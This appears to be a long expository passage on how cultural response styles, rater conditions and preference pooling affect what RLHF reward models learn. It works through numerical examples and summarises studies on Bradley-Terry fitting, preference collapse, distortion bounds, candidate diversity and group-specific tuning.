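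The researchers also analysed answers in a format that other psychologists had designed to avoid some of these problems. Participants read short descriptions of people and said how much each person was like them. The tendency to say yes persisted, but it had shifted and was now strongest in cultures that value self-reliance and consistency. The two formats asked about different subjects, which may explain part of the change, but using a new kind of scale evidently does not guarantee that response styles will disappear.

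### Judging oneself against compatriots

People judge themselves against those around them, so their self-ratings can hide or even reverse a real difference between countries. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) explains this reference-group effect using height. (A Likert scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) A man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall will probably feel tall if the average man in his country is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 will feel short if the average is 6 feet. If both rate their height from 1 to 5, the shorter man may give himself the higher score.

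Heine's team suspected this effect because questionnaires had given little support to the theory of independent and interdependent selves. Of 76 published comparisons between East Asians and North Americans, 42 fit the theory's prediction and 34 showed the opposite, which is about what chance would produce. Yet when the team showed 14 academic specialists on Japan the 23 statements of a standard questionnaire, most of them agreed with the theory on every statement. All 14 thought that "I respect people who are modest about themselves" was more typical of Japanese people.

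The team then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone completed it three times: once in its usual form, once comparing themselves with most Japanese people and once comparing themselves with most North Americans. These were the average scores:

| Comparison | Independence: Canadians | Independence: Japanese | Interdependence: Canadians | Interdependence: Japanese |
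|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 3.79 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 2.98 |
| With the other country | 3.81 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 3.24 |
| With their own country | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 2.62 |

On the usual form of the questionnaire, the Japanese students did not appear more interdependent than the Canadians. They did when each group compared itself with people from the other country. Because asking people to compare themselves with "most Japanese" could lead them to rely on a stereotype, the team also analysed older data collected without mentioning any comparison. They subtracted interdependence from independence so that a general habit of agreeing would not affect the score. Canadians scored only 0.04 points higher than Japanese people, but European-Canadians scored 0.38 points higher than Asian-Canadians. Heine and colleagues argue that the two Canadian groups differed more because they judged themselves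 by a similar standard.

Critics such as David Matsumoto draw the simpler conclusion from the questionnaires that Japanese people are no more collectivist than Americans. They would then need another explanation for the difference within Canada, perhaps something about being an immigrant or a member of a minority.

A more recent preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, tests the effect using national wealth. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, their ratings of their own social position should be unrelated to their country's wealth. In two large international surveys, people in richer countries rated themselves higher. This is good evidence against an extreme version of the effect. But Heine's team had said that comparison with others is only one influence on self-ratings, and a partial effect would shrink a national difference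 without removing it. People may also know more about foreigners' wealth than about their modesty.

The effect may also matter less for self-esteem. Heine and his co-authors note that Japanese and North Americans differ clearly in self-esteem whichever method researchers use, and suggest that people asked about their confidence may rely more on their own feelings than on comparisons with people around them.

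When people rate AI output, the problem lies mainly in how they describe themselves. If a Japanese rater finds a draft boastful by Japanese standards, her standard is part of the preference that engineers want to learn. But suppose that Japanese raters choose modest drafts more often than Canadians do, while both groups rate their own modesty 4 out of 7 because they compare themselves with their compatriots. A researcher would wrongly conclude that modesty had nothing to do with the difference. Comparing raters within Japan would be safer, because they share a standard.

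### What a choice between two answers removes

A simple model shows when response styles matter. Suppose that a rater's score for an answer is

score = a + b × liking

where a is how high she scores in general and b, which is above zero, is how widely she spreads her scores. If she scores two answers to the same prompt, the difference is b × (difference in liking). Her a has cancelled, and because b is positive, the answer she likes more still gets the higher score. If she simply chooses one of the two, b disappears as well.

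Two raters can prefer draft 1 to draft 2 by the same amount and still score the drafts differently on a slider from 1 to 100. For example, the first rater gives them 70 and 40, while the second, who uses less of the scale, gives them 60 and 50. If engineers convert these scores into choices, the two raters' records are identical. But if they weight each comparison by the difference in scores, the first rater counts three times as much as the second.

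This can reverse the majority. Suppose 100 raters who score like the first prefer the proud draft by one unit, and 200 who score like the second prefer the modest draft by one unit. The modest draft wins two to one if every choice counts equally, but the proud draft wins by 3,000 to 2,000 if choices are weighted by score differences. The same can happen if engineers use margins, training the reward model to put more distance between two answers when raters' scores were further apart. If they discarded every pair scored less than 15 points apart as too close to call, the 200 raters who preferred the modest draft would have no influence.

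Five-point scales can lose preferences even without weights. Suppose a rater's a is 3 and her likings for two drafts are −0.6 and 0.6. With a b of 1, her scores would be 2.4 and 3.6, which round to 2 and 4. With a b of 0.5, they would be 2.7 and 3.3, which both round to 3, so her preference becomes a tie. A slider avoids most of this rounding, but its finer scores make it more tempting to use the size of the differences. How much the choice of scale affects a tuned model is a separate question, which Ali and colleagues have tested by fine-tuning.

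Stretching each rater's scores until everyone's had the same spread could correct for cautious use of the scale, but it would also exaggerate the opinions of raters whose preferences really are mild. Engineers can't tell from the scores alone which of the two explains a narrow spread.

The term a cancels only when the same person scores both answers. A country's average score for a model still includes a, but PRISM's rankings do not, because they depend only on which answer scored higher. Zhang's participants picked answers instead of scoring them, so neither a nor b can explain why Indians chose the default less often than Americans. End-avoidance also cannot explain why Ge's Chinese respondents chose an AI with feelings more often than European Americans did.

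### What paired choice leaves in

Any influence on which answer a rater picks will remain in the data, including the rater's guess at what the company wants. Suppose a fifth of the raters in one country pick the friendlier answer because they think the company would like them to, and the rest are evenly split. The friendlier answer will win 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in a country where nobody tries to please the company. The ten-point gap comes from politeness or worry about being paid, though it looks like a difference in taste. Screening can encourage such guessing, as when OpenAI selected raters partly for agreeing with its researchers.

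Raters who read the answers in a second language may miss a difference in tone and choose at random. Payment per comparison could have the same effect by rewarding speed. If 80 per cent of people in each of two countries prefer the modest draft, but raters in one country choose at random 30 per cent of the time, the modest draft will win only 71 per cent of choices there. The reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model then falls from 1.39 to 0.90, and raters there seem to care less about modesty. Translating the answers makes them easier to understand but can change their tone, since a literal translation of a friendly sentence may sound childish or too familiar, and raters would then disagree because they had read different texts.

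Fatigue and mood also affect judgements. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under lasting strain may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and delay any advice. Much of this strain could come from reading about violence or abuse, in the prompts they compare or in separate work labelling harmful material. Low pay, insecure contracts and high quotas could add to it. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters. Most of the evidence it cites about working conditions comes from content moderation.

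Hiring more raters would not remove the bias that strain introduces. If 20 per cent of judgements come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by three points, however many judgements the company collects. A rise from 50 to 53 per cent changes the reward difference by about 0.12, which tuning can then enlarge.

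Shared conditions would also make the data less informative than they look. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in five groups of 200, where each group shares the same working conditions. If the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured that correlation among people who rate AI outputs, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

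The main danger in comparing countries is that working conditions differ too. If a company's raters in one country spend their mornings labelling violent posts and its raters elsewhere do not, the first group's preference for comforting answers could look cultural even if the work caused it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk leave open whether culture also changes how people react to strain.

The rating format does not affect who the raters are. A sample of young, English-speaking online workers has the same makeup whether they rate drafts with a slider or click on the better one.

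### When self-descriptions and ratings share a style

To test whether raters' views of themselves affect their preferences, a researcher has to relate what raters say about themselves to how they judge answers. If both are ratings, the same response style can affect both and produce a correlation between them.

If some raters give high numbers to everything, their self-esteem ratings and their scores for an AI's answers can correlate even when self-esteem is unrelated to how much they like the answers. If this habit accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in each measure, it will produce a correlation of 0.20 on its own. In a study of 400 raters, a correlation that large would easily pass the usual test of significance.

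Psychologists use the term method variance for variation that comes from how something is measured rather than from the thing itself. It is a familiar problem in other research. Tan, Kraus and colleagues combined 357 studies in *The Association Between Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status and Subjective Well-Being* and concluded that shared method variance partly explained the link between how people rate their social position and how satisfied they say they are.

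Even researchers who study response styles can mistake rating habits for values. Chen's team reported that students with more individualist views used the ends of scales more often, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.24 in Japan, Taiwan and the United States. But they measured individualism on seven-point scales too, and the average student leaned towards it on nearly every question. A student who liked the ends of a scale would therefore have tended to score as more individualist whatever her real views. In Taiwan, the correlation was weakest for the two questions on which students leaned least towards individualism, as this explanation predicts, but the Japanese results do not follow the same pattern.

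Smith and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as self-reliant, consistent and different from others gave more extreme answers. If a person's response style comes partly from how she sees herself, subtracting that style from her answers also removes some of what the researcher is trying to measure. They recommend including questions worded in opposite directions and fitting a statistical model in which the tendency to agree is separate from the traits but allowed to correlate with them. They add that doing the same for extreme answers is harder.

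Having raters choose between answers removes a and b from one side of the comparison, so a habit of giving high numbers can no longer link the two sides. A wish to look good can still link them, because someone who wants to impress the researcher may describe herself as modest and then choose the modest draft for the same reason.

### Separating style from preference

Forced choice can also reduce the effect of this wish to impress on self-descriptions. Instead of rating herself on "considerate" and "hard-working", a person says which describes her better. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, review evidence that people fake less on such tests. In their own test, they paired statements that were almost equally flattering, since otherwise a person could just pick the nicer one. They gave it to nine language models playing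 invented characters. Instructions to make a good impression distorted the models' scores much less than on an ordinary rating scale. Researchers studying modesty would need to match the pairs separately in each country, because a modest statement may be more flattering in Japan than in Canada.

The simplest way to score forced-choice answers is misleading. If each chosen statement earns one point, everyone who answers 30 pairs gets 30 points in total, whether they think well or badly of themselves in every respect. The scores can show which traits a person puts first, but not how favourably she judges herself overall. Okada and colleagues instead use a statistical model that infers each person's level on every trait from the pattern of choices.

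Anchoring vignettes keep the rating scale but give everyone the same points of reference. Raters first score two invented people for boastfulness, such as a woman who never mentions an award and a man who brings his up at every lunch, and then score themselves. Suppose one rater gives the woman 2, the man 10 and herself 8, while another gives 4, 8 and 7. Both place themselves three quarters of the way from the woman to the man, so their different numbers reflect the same self-image. In the simple model, researchers can use the two vignettes to remove both a and b. A company could do the same for AI answers by having all its raters score the same two reference answers. The method fails if people in different countries understand the vignettes differently, for example if mentioning an award at lunch is routine in one country and shocking in another.

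Researchers can also test whether a set of questions measures the same thing in each group. Suppose Japanese and Canadian respondents who give the same answers to four of five questions about modesty differ by a whole point on the fifth. The fifth question probably means something different in one of the languages, and the researchers should drop or rewrite it. This test can miss a habit that shifts all five answers equally, so it works better alongside vignettes or questions worded in opposite directions.

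Repeated ratings help separate weak preferences from careless rating. If a rater has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the modest draft each time she sees a pair, she will make the same choice twice 82 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, that falls to 58 per cent, and someone clicking at random will repeat her choice half the time. If raters in one country seem to have weaker preferences but also contradict themselves on pairs where one answer is plainly wrong, carelessness is the more likely cause. Showing the same pair early and late in a shift would help detect fatigue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for strain by checking whether preferences drift as raters read more distressing material, while accounting for changes in the prompts and instructions.

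The strongest check is often an experiment within each country. Heine's team recommend this approach and cite a study by Iyengar and Lepper, in which children from different cultural backgrounds differed greatly in how long they persisted at a task, but only when they believed their mothers had chosen it for them. A general difference in diligence or liking for the task should have appeared in the other conditions too. Researchers could ask raters to compare modest and proud drafts about the user's own work, and then about a colleague's. If Japanese raters chose the modest draft more often than Canadians only when users were describing their own work, the cause could not be a habit that raters bring to every comparison.

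## What does a reward model learn when cultures disagree?

Suppose two groups of raters have different tastes, and researchers have ruled out rating habits, fatigue and translation as explanations for the difference. A company that trains one reward model on both groups' choices can lose this difference when it pools the choices, or earlier, when it decides which answers to show the raters.

### One reward for two groups

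Suppose raters in group A choose the proud draft of the hospital administrator's self-appraisal over the modest one 80 per cent of the time, while raters in group B choose it 30 per cent.

If group A chooses the proud draft 80 per cent of the time, group B chooses it 30 per cent of the time, and group A makes 60 per cent of all the choices, the pooled rate for the proud draft is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30, or 60 per cent. The best-fitting reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in favour of the proud draft. Separate reward models would have gaps of 1.39 for group A and −0.85 for group B. The pooled model predicts that any rater will choose the proud draft 60 per cent of the time, which is wrong for both groups.

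Suppose the company hires more people from group B, so that group A makes only 30 per cent of the choices, while each group's preferences stay the same. The pooled rate falls to 45 per cent and the reward gap becomes −0.20, so the modest draft now has the higher reward. The ranking reverses when group A's share of the choices falls below 40 per cent.

### How tuning sharpens the result

Tuning multiplies the starting model's odds of writing the proud draft by exp(gap/τ), where gap is the difference in reward between the two drafts and τ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If group A makes up 60 per cent of the pool, the gap is 0.405. If the starting model also writes both drafts equally often and τ is 0.1, the odds become exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The tuned model then writes the proud draft 98 per cent of the time, although only 60 per cent of raters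 preferred it.

| Group A's share of the pool | Raters choosing the proud draft | Reward gap | Tuned model writes the proud draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | under 0.1% |

Cutting group A's share from 50 to 30 per cent shifts the raters' overall choices by only ten percentage points, but it changes the assistant from mostly proud to mostly modest.

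Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and engineers maximise reward with no penalty, the tuned model will always give that answer. A penalty reduces the effect. With τ at 0.1 and a model that initially gives both answers equally often, a 51:49 split among raters becomes about 60:40 in the model's answers. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly, so better reward data would not remove it.

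They also point out that the penalty passes the starting model's leanings on to the tuned model. Suppose the starting model writes the proud draft 80 per cent of the time, τ is 1, and group A makes up 30 per cent of the pool. Raters slightly prefer the modest draft, but the tuned model still writes the proud one 77 per cent of the time. If a model first learned from mostly American text, a cultural leaning of this kind could survive tuning on the preferences of raters who do not share it.

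To correct this, Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. The exact solution then reproduces the reward model's percentages, here 60:40, regardless of the starting model. They apply the bonus only to answers that resemble natural language, presumably because rewarding variety among all possible strings would also reward nonsense. In tests on two small models, the method reduced a measure of the distance between the tuned model's behaviour and the reward model's preferences by 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B and 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B.

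It is debatable whether an assistant should match these percentages. If users resemble the raters and the assistant always writes the proud draft, 60 per cent of users get the draft they prefer. If it writes the drafts in a ratio of 60:40, only 52 per cent do. Sharpening helps the average user but hurts group B, where 46 per cent of users get the draft they prefer with the 60:40 mixture and 30 per cent do when every draft is proud. An assistant that knew each user's group and wrote that group's favourite draft would give 76 per cent of all users the draft they prefer.

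### Why the ranking resembles a Borda count

A reward model usually receives no information about the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Culture is hidden context if nothing in the prompt reveals it. If one group writes in Hindi and another in English, a reward model can learn a different reward for each language, but if both groups write in English, it has to combine their preferences.

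Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters disagree, a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who choose it over another answer, averaged across all the other answers. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any reward. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, so their rankings only roughly match the Borda count.

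A Borda count picks the majority's favourite when there are two drafts, but may not when there are three. Suppose the company adds a clumsy draft, which is as modest as the modest draft but badly written. For simplicity, assume that all 60 raters in group A rank the drafts proud, modest, clumsy, from best to worst, and all 40 in group B rank them modest, clumsy, proud.

| Draft | Chosen over proud | Chosen over modest | Chosen over clumsy | Borda count |
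|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proud | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Modest | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these percentages gives the modest draft the highest reward, about 0.3 above the proud draft's, although 60 per cent of raters prefer the proud draft to both of its rivals. If the company had left out the clumsy draft, which nobody prefers to the modest one, the proud draft would have had the higher reward. The outcome of a cultural disagreement can therefore depend on which other answers are in the comparisons.

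Raters could exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If group A's raters falsely claimed to prefer the clumsy draft to the modest one, the modest draft's Borda count would fall to 40 per cent and the proud draft would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive. Paid raters rarely know enough about the other comparisons to act on it, so an organised campaign among users who give feedback seems a more realistic threat.

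### When the ranking misses the average

A reward model can fail to reflect how much people like an answer on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from families with high incomes, and they slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. The few poorer users need that information badly. The reward model still learns to favor answers that omit it, because raters' choices show which answer they preferred but not how much the difference mattered to them.

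The reward model's ranking matches average liking if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. Cultural disagreement probably breaks this condition, since people from different cultures may disagree strongly about self-praise but hardly at all about whether a date is correct.

In general, no method can recover average liking from such choices. In the example with three drafts, suppose group A's liking is 0.9 for the modest draft and 1 for the proud one, while group B's is 1 for the modest draft and 0 for the proud one. The modest draft is then much better on average, at 0.94 against 0.60. If group A's liking for the modest draft is instead only 0.1, and group B likes the proud draft almost as much as the modest one, the proud draft is much better on average. Raters make the same choices in both cases.

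Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single number, so that engineers can use a wide range as a sign of hidden disagreement. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which criterion each rater had used. One version of the method attributed 11 per cent of the variation in value to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness data alone, 23 per cent on the harmlessness data alone, and 47 per cent on both combined. The method might also flag answers on which cultures disagree, but it would not show which culture preferred which answer.

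### How far satisfaction can fall

People's choices contain a little more information about strength of feeling if they are somewhat random, because a rater who barely prefers an answer will choose it less consistently than one who strongly prefers it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much this helps. They assume that each rater follows her own Bradley-Terry model, with liking measured from 0 to 1 and a number β that determines how reliably choices follow liking. At a β of 5, a rater chooses an answer she rates 1 over one she rates 0 about 99 per cent of the time.

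Their measure, distortion, is the highest average liking that any tuned model could have achieved, divided by the average liking that the method did achieve, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and at 2 people are half as satisfied as they could have been. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. Collecting more comparisons does not lower it if each comes from a new rater.

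The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose that 20 per cent of raters give one draft a 1 and all the others a 0. The remaining 80 per cent give that draft a 0 and each of the others 0.1. With β at 5, the minority nearly always chooses its favourite, while the majority chooses that draft 38 per cent of the time because its preference is weak. Overall, every draft wins half of its comparisons, so the data look random, even though the minority's favourite has an average liking of 0.20, against 0.08 for the rest. A cultural minority could be in this position if it considers one form of address essential and the other raters hardly notice it.

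Several comparisons from the same rater could help, because the minority's choices would form a recognisable pattern, but Gölz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF cannot use this pattern. Even without the penalty, the worst case for RLHF grows at least in proportion to β, and it is roughly twice the unavoidable minimum when β is large. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially.

The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve one answer that the tuned model will hardly ever produce. The reward model fits those comparisons closely but scores two other answers wrongly because raters seldom compared them with each other. The penalty keeps the tuned model away from the first answer, so it must produce one of the other two. Engineers usually collect comparisons between answers generated by the starting model, which should make such a mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave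 open how bad the worst case is with comparisons collected this way.

A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a direct vote, rather than fitting rewards. In the example with the clumsy draft, it would always write the proud draft, which beats each of the other drafts by 60 to 40. The guarantee is for the worst case, so other methods can still do better in some cases. If group B hates the proud draft and group A hardly minds the modest one, for example, the Borda count gives a better result.

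All of these results compare a method with the best single policy for everyone, which may be a poor policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, where each group rates its own favourite answer 1 and the other group's favourite 0. Any single policy averages 0.5, while a policy given the user's group can average 1.

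They also measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. They grouped people by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. For the group that fared worst relative to its own best fixed mixture of coffees, distortion was 1.28 under Nash learning for the whole population and 1.08 under a policy that took groups into account. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with random coffee than with a policy learned from everyone's pooled choices.

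The groups in the study, such as coffee drinkers, are not cultures, and the researchers picked them partly by looking at a reserved portion of the data. Their theory predicts a large benefit only when members of a group share a favourite. In the surveys of AI answers, most of the disagreement was among people in the same country, so knowing a user's country would probably help less than the example of invented groups A and B suggests.

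### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues looked for a way to pool choices that comes closer to average liking without asking who made them. They first show why standard fitting can fail to reflect average liking. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters have a reward gap of 1 in favour of the proud draft, and 30 per cent have a gap of 3 against it. The average gap is −0.2, so the modest draft is better on average. But the proud draft wins 53 per cent of the choices, so standard fitting gives it the higher reward. Even if the minority's gap grew to 100, the proud draft would win 51 per cent.

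When the differences between paired answers follow a bell curve, standard fitting in effect weights each rater by p(1 − p), averaged over the pairs, where p is the probability that the rater chooses the first answer. A rater who is evenly torn gets a weight of 0.25, and one who chooses the same way 95 per cent of the time gets about 0.05, so people with firm preferences count for less. If one culture's raters feel strongly about modesty and another's do not, the first group will have less influence than its size and the strength of its preferences would justify.

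Standard fitting scores the reward model with a measure called cross-entropy, which favors matching the percentage of raters who chose each answer. The sign estimator instead counts only how often the model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one, so it favors agreeing with the majority on as many pairs as possible, regardless of the size of each majority. With the clumsy draft in the pool, it would rank the proud draft first, then the modest one, then the clumsy one, which agrees with the majority on all three pairs.

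This recovers the order of answers by average reward if raters' departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every rater who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. The answer with the higher average reward then also wins more than half of the choices. Standard fitting can fail even under this condition.

Two cultural groups of unequal size do not usually meet this condition. In the 70:30 example, the majority prefers the proud draft, so the sign estimator would also rank it first, making the same mistake as standard fitting. The method works better for a population whose tastes are spread evenly around a middle than for one with a firm minority.

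Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated Americans, whose preferences were not symmetric. They represented each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the answers, then measured the angle between the fitted weights and the true average, where 0 degrees is a perfect match and 90 means no relation. The sign estimator reduced the angle from 63 degrees with standard fitting to 41. It also reduced the share of answer pairs on which the fitted reward disagreed with the average, from about 12 to 8 per cent. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between the simulated people, that share rose to 18 per cent with standard fitting and 11 per cent with the sign estimator.

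They also tried an algorithm that sorts people into groups and fits a reward model to each. Using two groups worked better than standard fitting but worse than the sign estimator, and using three or five groups worked worse than using two. The results are encouraging for a change that needs no information about raters, but a language model supplied all the choices. The output is still one reward for everybody, so even with a perfect estimate of the average, group B would get group A's draft whenever the average favoured it.

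### Answers that raters never see

The calculations so far assume that raters saw both a proud and a modest draft. Suppose instead that the model wrote two proud drafts, one longer than the other, and that 55 per cent of raters in each group chose the longer one. The company would conclude that the two groups agree, although their choices would have differed by 50 points if one of the drafts had been modest.

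If the reward is a weighted sum of modesty and length, and both drafts are equally modest, the modesty term cancels in the difference r1 − r2. Any weight on modesty then fits the raters' choices equally well, and adding raters or pooling their choices better cannot determine that weight.

Developers usually produce the candidate answers by giving the same model a request several times, with some randomness in the choice of each word. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the answers vary, using the everyday requests from their 15,000-person survey. On average across models, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers contained at least one expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent contained at least one expressing survival values. Adding more randomness did not reliably help, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

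If a model wrote a traditional answer equally often for every request, a figure of 15 per cent would mean about one answer in 25 was traditional. A rater would need to read about 23 separately generated answers to have a 60 per cent chance of seeing one.

Zhang and colleagues reached 60 per cent with four answers by asking one model to write all four at once, instructing it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". Coverage of survival values rose from 30 to 53 per cent. The instruction named no particular values, so the models could evidently write such answers but seldom did by default. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one traditional answer in a set makes another less likely.

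They then tested whether the extra variety helps a model to learn. They took the opening messages from PRISM and built three sets of candidate answers: the original ones from 21 models, new ones that Llama 3.3 wrote independently, and new ones that Llama 3.3 wrote together under the instruction to be diverse. GPT-4o stood in for the raters. For each of the four values in turn, it chose whichever answer expressed that value more, as if everyone in the pool wanted, say, traditional answers. The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways:

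- showing the model ten examples in its prompt;
- training it to imitate the chosen answers;
- direct preference optimisation;
- reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o then judged whether the adapted model's answers expressed the value more than the original model's did. With either set of independently written candidates, including the set from 21 models, models adapted by the three methods that involve training won little more than half the comparisons, about what chance would give. With the diverse candidates, which came from a single model prompted for variety, they won around 70 to 90 per cent.

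This is strong evidence about candidates, because every simulated rater had the same clear preference and training still failed to learn it when the candidate answers were similar. It is weaker evidence about people. GPT-4o made the training choices, and on a hand-labelled sample it chose correctly 86 per cent of the time for traditional and secular values and 78 per cent for survival and self-expression. GPT-4o also judged the results, so a model could have scored better by learning its quirks. Using the same judge throughout was still reasonable for comparing the three sets of candidates, since its errors affected all of them.

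For Community Alignment, which uses real raters, Zhang and colleagues generated three of the four opening answers together in this way and added a default one. Such answers may not differ in modesty, and a model's idea of a traditional answer may not appeal to traditional people. A rater in Brazil may reject a traditional answer because it reads like a caricature, and the reward model would then wrongly learn that she prefers secular advice. Having people from each culture write or check some of the answers would help prevent this.

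Standard fitting ranks each answer by how it does against all the others, so adding several weak modest drafts can raise the reward of a good one, as the clumsy draft did. A company that widens its candidates so that group B can express a preference may therefore change which group's preference the pooled reward model favors.

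## Do models tuned on different groups' ratings end up with different values?

Researchers can test whether raters' backgrounds affect an assistant's values by tuning copies of one model on different people's ratings and comparing the results. Earlier work, including a 2024 study by Ryan, Held and Yang, mostly examined models that others had already tuned. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) cites that study as evidence that models still favour Western answers after preference tuning. But researchers can't tell from a finished model whether its raters caused that leaning, because its original training text may lean the same way.

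### Raters in Germany and the United States

Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied the raters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2026). They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half living in the United States and half in Germany. Each person scored five answers on five qualities (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping), which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts touched on gender, and some were insulting to women. The answers came from a small model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

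Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, according to the paper, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages sound larger than they are, because they describe odds rather than scores. If 50 per cent of women put an answer at or above some level of toxicity, an 18 per cent cut in the odds means that about 45 per cent of otherwise similar men would do the same. The last column below makes this conversion for several comparisons, using odds ratios from an extended version of the paper (2025):

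| Raters compared | Quality | Odds ratio | Share in the first group if the second is at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men with women | Stereotyping | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black with White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Germany with United States | Toxicity | 0.93 | 48% |
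| Germany with United States | Emotional awareness | 1.08 | 52% |
| Germany with United States | Helpfulness | 0.86 | 46% |

Chance is unlikely to explain all of these differences. The researchers tested 14 characteristics against five qualities, and seven of the 70 results had a p-value of about 0.01 or less, compared with about one expected by chance.

None of the seven involved country. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities once the researchers held gender, age, politics and ethnicity constant, even though the two groups also read the answers in different languages. This does not show that the countries agree, because the p-value for toxicity is compatible with odds ratios from about 0.80 to 1.08, so a difference as large as the one between men and women remains just possible. Germany and the United States are both rich Western countries, and research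 on self-evaluation gives little reason to expect a large gap between them. The result provides no evidence about raters in Japan or Pakistan.

### Models tuned by gender, politics and ethnicity

Ali and colleagues then tuned models on the ratings of one group at a time. They compared women with men on toxicity, and compared liberals with conservatives and White raters with Black raters on emotional awareness, using an equal number of ratings from each group. They did not tune models by country. They repeated each comparison on seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all of which other developers had altered to remove safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini scored each of the tuned models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no.

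Averaged over the seven models, tuning on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than tuning on men's. GPT-4o-mini classified about five more answers in 100 as emotionally aware when models were tuned on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives (0.049), and from White rather than Black raters (0.046). Ratings of one quality had no detectable effect on the other. For instance, models tuned on men's and women's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness.

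Relative to the overall effect of tuning, some of these differences are small and others are large. Tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the versions tuned on men's and women's ratings, so men and women pushed the model in much the same direction. Tuning on everybody's ratings of emotional awareness raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, so gaps of nearly 0.05 between groups are large by comparison.

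Surprisingly, models tuned on the ratings of Black and conservative raters scored lower on emotional awareness than models tuned on those of White and liberal raters, even though Black and conservative raters had found the answers more emotionally aware. Raters who approve of most answers may give the model less contrast to learn from. The result may also reflect the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which applied one standard of emotional awareness to every model. If that standard resembles the taste of White liberals, models tuned on their ratings will score higher. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the judge about 85 per cent of the time, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out a bias of a few points. Black raters might have preferred the answers of the model tuned on Black raters, but the experiment did not test this.

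Raters within each group also agreed little with one another. When raters of the same ethnicity, politics or gender judged toxicity, their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model tuned on conservatives' ratings has therefore learned from people who often disagreed.

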